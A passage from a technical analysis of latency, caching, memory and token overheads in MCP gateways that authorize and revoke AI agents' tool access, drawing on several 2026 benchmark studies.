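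Uppala also timed 1,000 requests for the tool list, after 50 warm-up requests, with everything on one machine:

| Stage, in milliseconds | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the agent's token | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Work out which kinds of tool it may use | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Query the tool database | 1.385 | 2.391 | 4.282 |
| Filter the tools again | 0.050 | 0.066 | 0.092 |
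| Encode the reply | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.067 |
| **All processing in the proxy** | **1.523** | **2.521** | **4.426** |
| Total time for the client | 2.781 | 4.074 | 6.074 |

The database query accounts for about 91% of the median processing time, so a faster authorization check would barely reduce it. Uppala's introduction gives the overhead as less than 2 milliseconds per request, which is true of the median processing time but not of the 95th percentile or the client's total.

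The table covers tool discovery, which an agent may need only once per session. The proxy makes another check when the agent calls a tool, but Uppala reports no separate time for it. The client's requests never left the machine, so the times include sending an HTTP request but not network travel. Uppala lists network delays, an external policy store and heavy load as sources of additional overhead in a production system.

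Distance could easily matter more than processing. If the detour through the gateway adds 1 millisecond to each call, 200 calls take an extra 0.2 seconds. If the gateway is on another continent and the detour adds 100 milliseconds, they take an extra 20 seconds. (Both delays are assumptions.)

### What GatewayBench timed

The largest study of MCP gateways, *GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reports delays hundreds of times longer than those Uppala reports. It compared seven widely used gateways. Four have flat tool lists, so the model receives every tool's description at the start. The other three are hierarchical and give the model a few discovery tools for finding the rest.

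The benchmark has 524 tasks. The main experiments used 450 of them and ran each configuration once. Zheng and colleagues added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools to each task, taken from a pool of 11,118 real tool descriptions. The added tools returned only an error if the agent called them.

The flat gateways averaged about 0.6 seconds per tool call, however many tools the researchers added. Two of the three hierarchical gateways, Strata and Bifrost, averaged about 0.2 and 0.1 seconds. The third, Enkrypt, slowed from 2.6 to 5.4 seconds as the number of tools grew.

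The 0.6 seconds for a flat gateway includes forwarding the call to the tool's server and waiting for the answer. None of the seven configurations connects the agent directly to the servers, so there is no baseline for calculating how much of that time the gateway adds.

The hierarchical averages also include calls to the discovery tools, so some of Strata's and Bifrost's short times may come from lookups that never reach a tool server. Enkrypt's discovery calls return long lists of servers and tools that include details the agent doesn't need, such as internal commands and connection settings. None of these figures isolates the effect of an authorization check or a membrane.

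The time for a whole task is more informative. These are the averages for agents using GPT-5.4:

| | Flat, no added tools | Flat, 1,500 added | Hierarchical, no added tools | Hierarchical, 1,500 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 20.8 s | 64.1 s | 30.1 s | 38.7 s |
| Tokens per turn | 8,300 | 233,300 | 9,100 | 12,600 |
| Tasks completed | 87.2% | 83.3% | 85.1% | 85.6% |

Hierarchical gateways are slower than flat ones when there are few tools, because the agent spends extra turns on discovery. They are faster when there are many tools, because with a flat gateway the model has to process every description on every turn. The hierarchical design also needs a capable model. With the older GPT-5.1 and the same agent software, agents completed only 47.5% of tasks through hierarchical gateways before any tools were added, compared with 75.3% through flat ones.

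### Caching in a 200-call session

*AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority between agents, verifies its signed tokens locally. In a test with a live model, it added an average of 2.351 milliseconds to a total of 2,749. As with AgentCap's signatures, though, the gateway must still check the session's current status, which may be stored on another machine.

Suppose an agent makes 200 calls in 20 minutes, one every six seconds, and looking up the session in a remote revocation record takes 20 milliseconds. The local check takes 0.15 milliseconds, roughly AgentCap's time for a three-level chain.

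| Where the gateway gets the session's status | Remote lookups | Time added to the session | Calls that can get through after a revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own memory, updated by the revocation command | 0 | 0.03 s | None, once every copy has confirmed |
| Remote record, on every call | 200 | 4.03 s | One caught between its lookup and being sent |
| Remote record, cached for 10 seconds | 100 | 2.03 s | 1 from the cache |
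| Remote record, cached for 60 seconds | 20 | 0.43 s | Up to 9 from the cache |

Because the calls are so far apart, a 10-second cache only halves the lookups, and a 5-second cache would save none. Even without a cache, the lookups add little time. In one set of experiments described in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026), a GPT model took a median of 4.6 seconds per request. At that speed, 200 requests take more than 15 minutes, and 200 remote lookups add less than half a percent to that time. An agent that calls tools one at a time therefore has little reason to accept delayed revocation in exchange for speed.

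The case for caching is stronger when the agent writes a program that makes the calls. If each call takes 2 milliseconds (another assumption), 200 calls in a row take about 0.4 seconds. A remote lookup for each call raises that to 4.4 seconds, while a one-second cache needs only one lookup and adds almost nothing. But if the developer cancels just after that lookup, the other 199 calls can still go through. An operator who needs a cache here should limit it by number of calls as well as by time. If each lookup covers at most ten calls, the program needs 20 lookups, which add 0.4 seconds, and at most nine calls can go through on an outdated lookup.

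Keeping the epoch in the gateway's memory is better than either kind of cache. It moves the overhead from the calls to the revocation, which has to reach every copy of the gateway once. This is the sensible default for the gateway's own sessions, though each copy still needs a rule for what to do during an outage. It doesn't help with status that is stored only on an outside authorization server.

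*ACLE-MCP* (2026) tested a gate that lets a call through only if the latest appraisal of the remote tool service is no more than 200 milliseconds old. With the freshness checks removed, 20 of the 190 attacks that the gate should have blocked succeeded, including some that reused an out-of-date appraisal.

Removing the checks didn't make normal calls faster in that test. The 95th percentile was 37.32 milliseconds without them and 21.84 with them, which suggests that random variation was larger than the time the checks added. In a separate experiment, the complete system's 95th percentile was 15.34 milliseconds, compared with 12.20 for OAuth alone. The reported time for blocked calls was 356.13 milliseconds, but 350 of those were a delay the researchers inserted to make the appraisal too old.

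### Rewriting results

None of these studies measured a gateway that wraps every reference in every result. *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (2026) lists what a tool result could contain under the November 2025 version of MCP: text, images, audio, embedded resources and links to resources, along with a separate structured object, an error flag and metadata. A complete membrane would have to find references in all of these except the error flag.

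Liu's study comes closest to measuring the overhead of a membrane gateway. It compares HCP, Liu's own system for managing handles and tasks, with a gateway that checks an access control list. Both used the same real MCP server to copy a file, which took one read and one write. Liu timed 1,000 copies in each of two passes. In HCP's "sealed" mode, reading a protected file returns a handle instead of the text, and the agent can pass that handle to the tool that writes the copy. Liu also added sealed reads to the access control list gateway.

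| Configuration | Added to a 2.28 ms copy, first and second pass | Memory growth over 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | – | 0.7 MB |
| Access list | 0.10 and 0.03 ms | 0.7 MB |
| Access list with sealed reads | 0.17 and 0.14 ms | 1.3 MB |
| HCP | 0.26 and 0.31 ms | 7.7 MB |
| HCP with sealed reads | 0.20 and 0.17 ms | 10.1 MB |

Sealed reads added about a tenth of a millisecond to the access-list gateway. HCP was slightly faster with them than without, so differences this small may be mostly noise. Creating and exchanging a handle therefore seems to take little time. The tests didn't measure how long it takes to search a long result for identifiers, because the trusted software around the tool already identified what to protect.

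Applying a fixed rule to a short JSON result should also be quick. Free text takes longer to check if the operator uses a model to look for secrets in it. *Governed MCP* reports 358 milliseconds for its model-based check, and at that speed scanning 200 results would take 72 seconds. Fetching files for the agent can also be slow. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a 500-megabyte build takes at least four seconds to reach the gateway, and the agent waits that much longer if the gateway downloads the whole file before passing it on.

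A useful benchmark would run the same calls with and without rewriting, using both short and long results. It should also count the references the gateway missed, since a gateway that skips images and free text will look very fast.

### Storing handles

The size of the handle table depends mostly on what the tools return. At an assumed 500 bytes per row, including index entries, a session of 200 calls that each return three new references creates 600 rows, or 300 kilobytes. If each call instead returns a page of 100 search results with two identifiers each, the session creates 40,000 rows, or 20 megabytes. A thousand sessions of the second kind would need 20 gigabytes.

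Liu's memory figures make 500 bytes look reasonable. Adding sealed reads to the access-list gateway used about 600 more bytes per copy (0.6 megabytes per 1,000 copies). HCP's memory grew much more, mainly because of its records. After 1,000 copies without sealed reads, it held 2,000 tasks and 10,003 audit entries, and it had no way to delete or export them. If a gateway logs every decision, its log will therefore probably outgrow its handle table when results are short.

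The gateway can reuse a row when the same agent receives the same object again with the same permissions and parent. When a session ends, it can move the rows to disk for investigators. It could also do without most of the table by encrypting the real identifier and the epoch inside the handle, but the model would then have to read and write longer handles.

### Tokens in the model's context

A gateway can save more tokens than it adds. In GatewayBench's flat gateways, 1,500 extra tools added 225,000 tokens to each turn, or about 150 per tool. A membrane gateway removes the tools that a session doesn't include, which saves roughly 150 tokens per removed tool on every turn. It also removes the need to list permissions in the prompt, which Uppala estimates would take about 25,000 tokens per request for a registry of 500 tools.

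Hiding tools removes tokens from the context, but handles add them. If a long random handle takes 15 more tokens than the server's own short identifier, and each call involves four handles (three in the result and one in the arguments), the handles add 12,000 tokens to the context after 200 calls. The average over the session is 6,000 extra tokens per turn, about the same as 40 tool descriptions, so a gateway that hides more than 40 unneeded tools would still reduce the total.

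Handles also add time, because the model has to write them out. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, 15 extra tokens in a call's arguments take 0.15 seconds, which adds up to 30 seconds over 200 calls. The extra tokens in each call take 1,000 times as long as the local check in the worked example, so shortening the handles would save far more time than optimizing the check.

Short handles can be safe if the gateway authenticates each agent separately and searches only that agent's rows. The tester could then hold a handle as simple as `h_17`, because guessing `h_18` would at most reach something else the tester already holds. Unix file descriptors are similarly small numbers that have meaning only within one process.

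The tester would need a delegation to share `h_17` with another agent, because the same string would mean something different, or nothing, to that agent. The gateway must also never reuse a number after a revocation. Otherwise, an agent that reopens an old conversation could send `h_17` intending to commit to the cancelled branch, and change a different branch instead.
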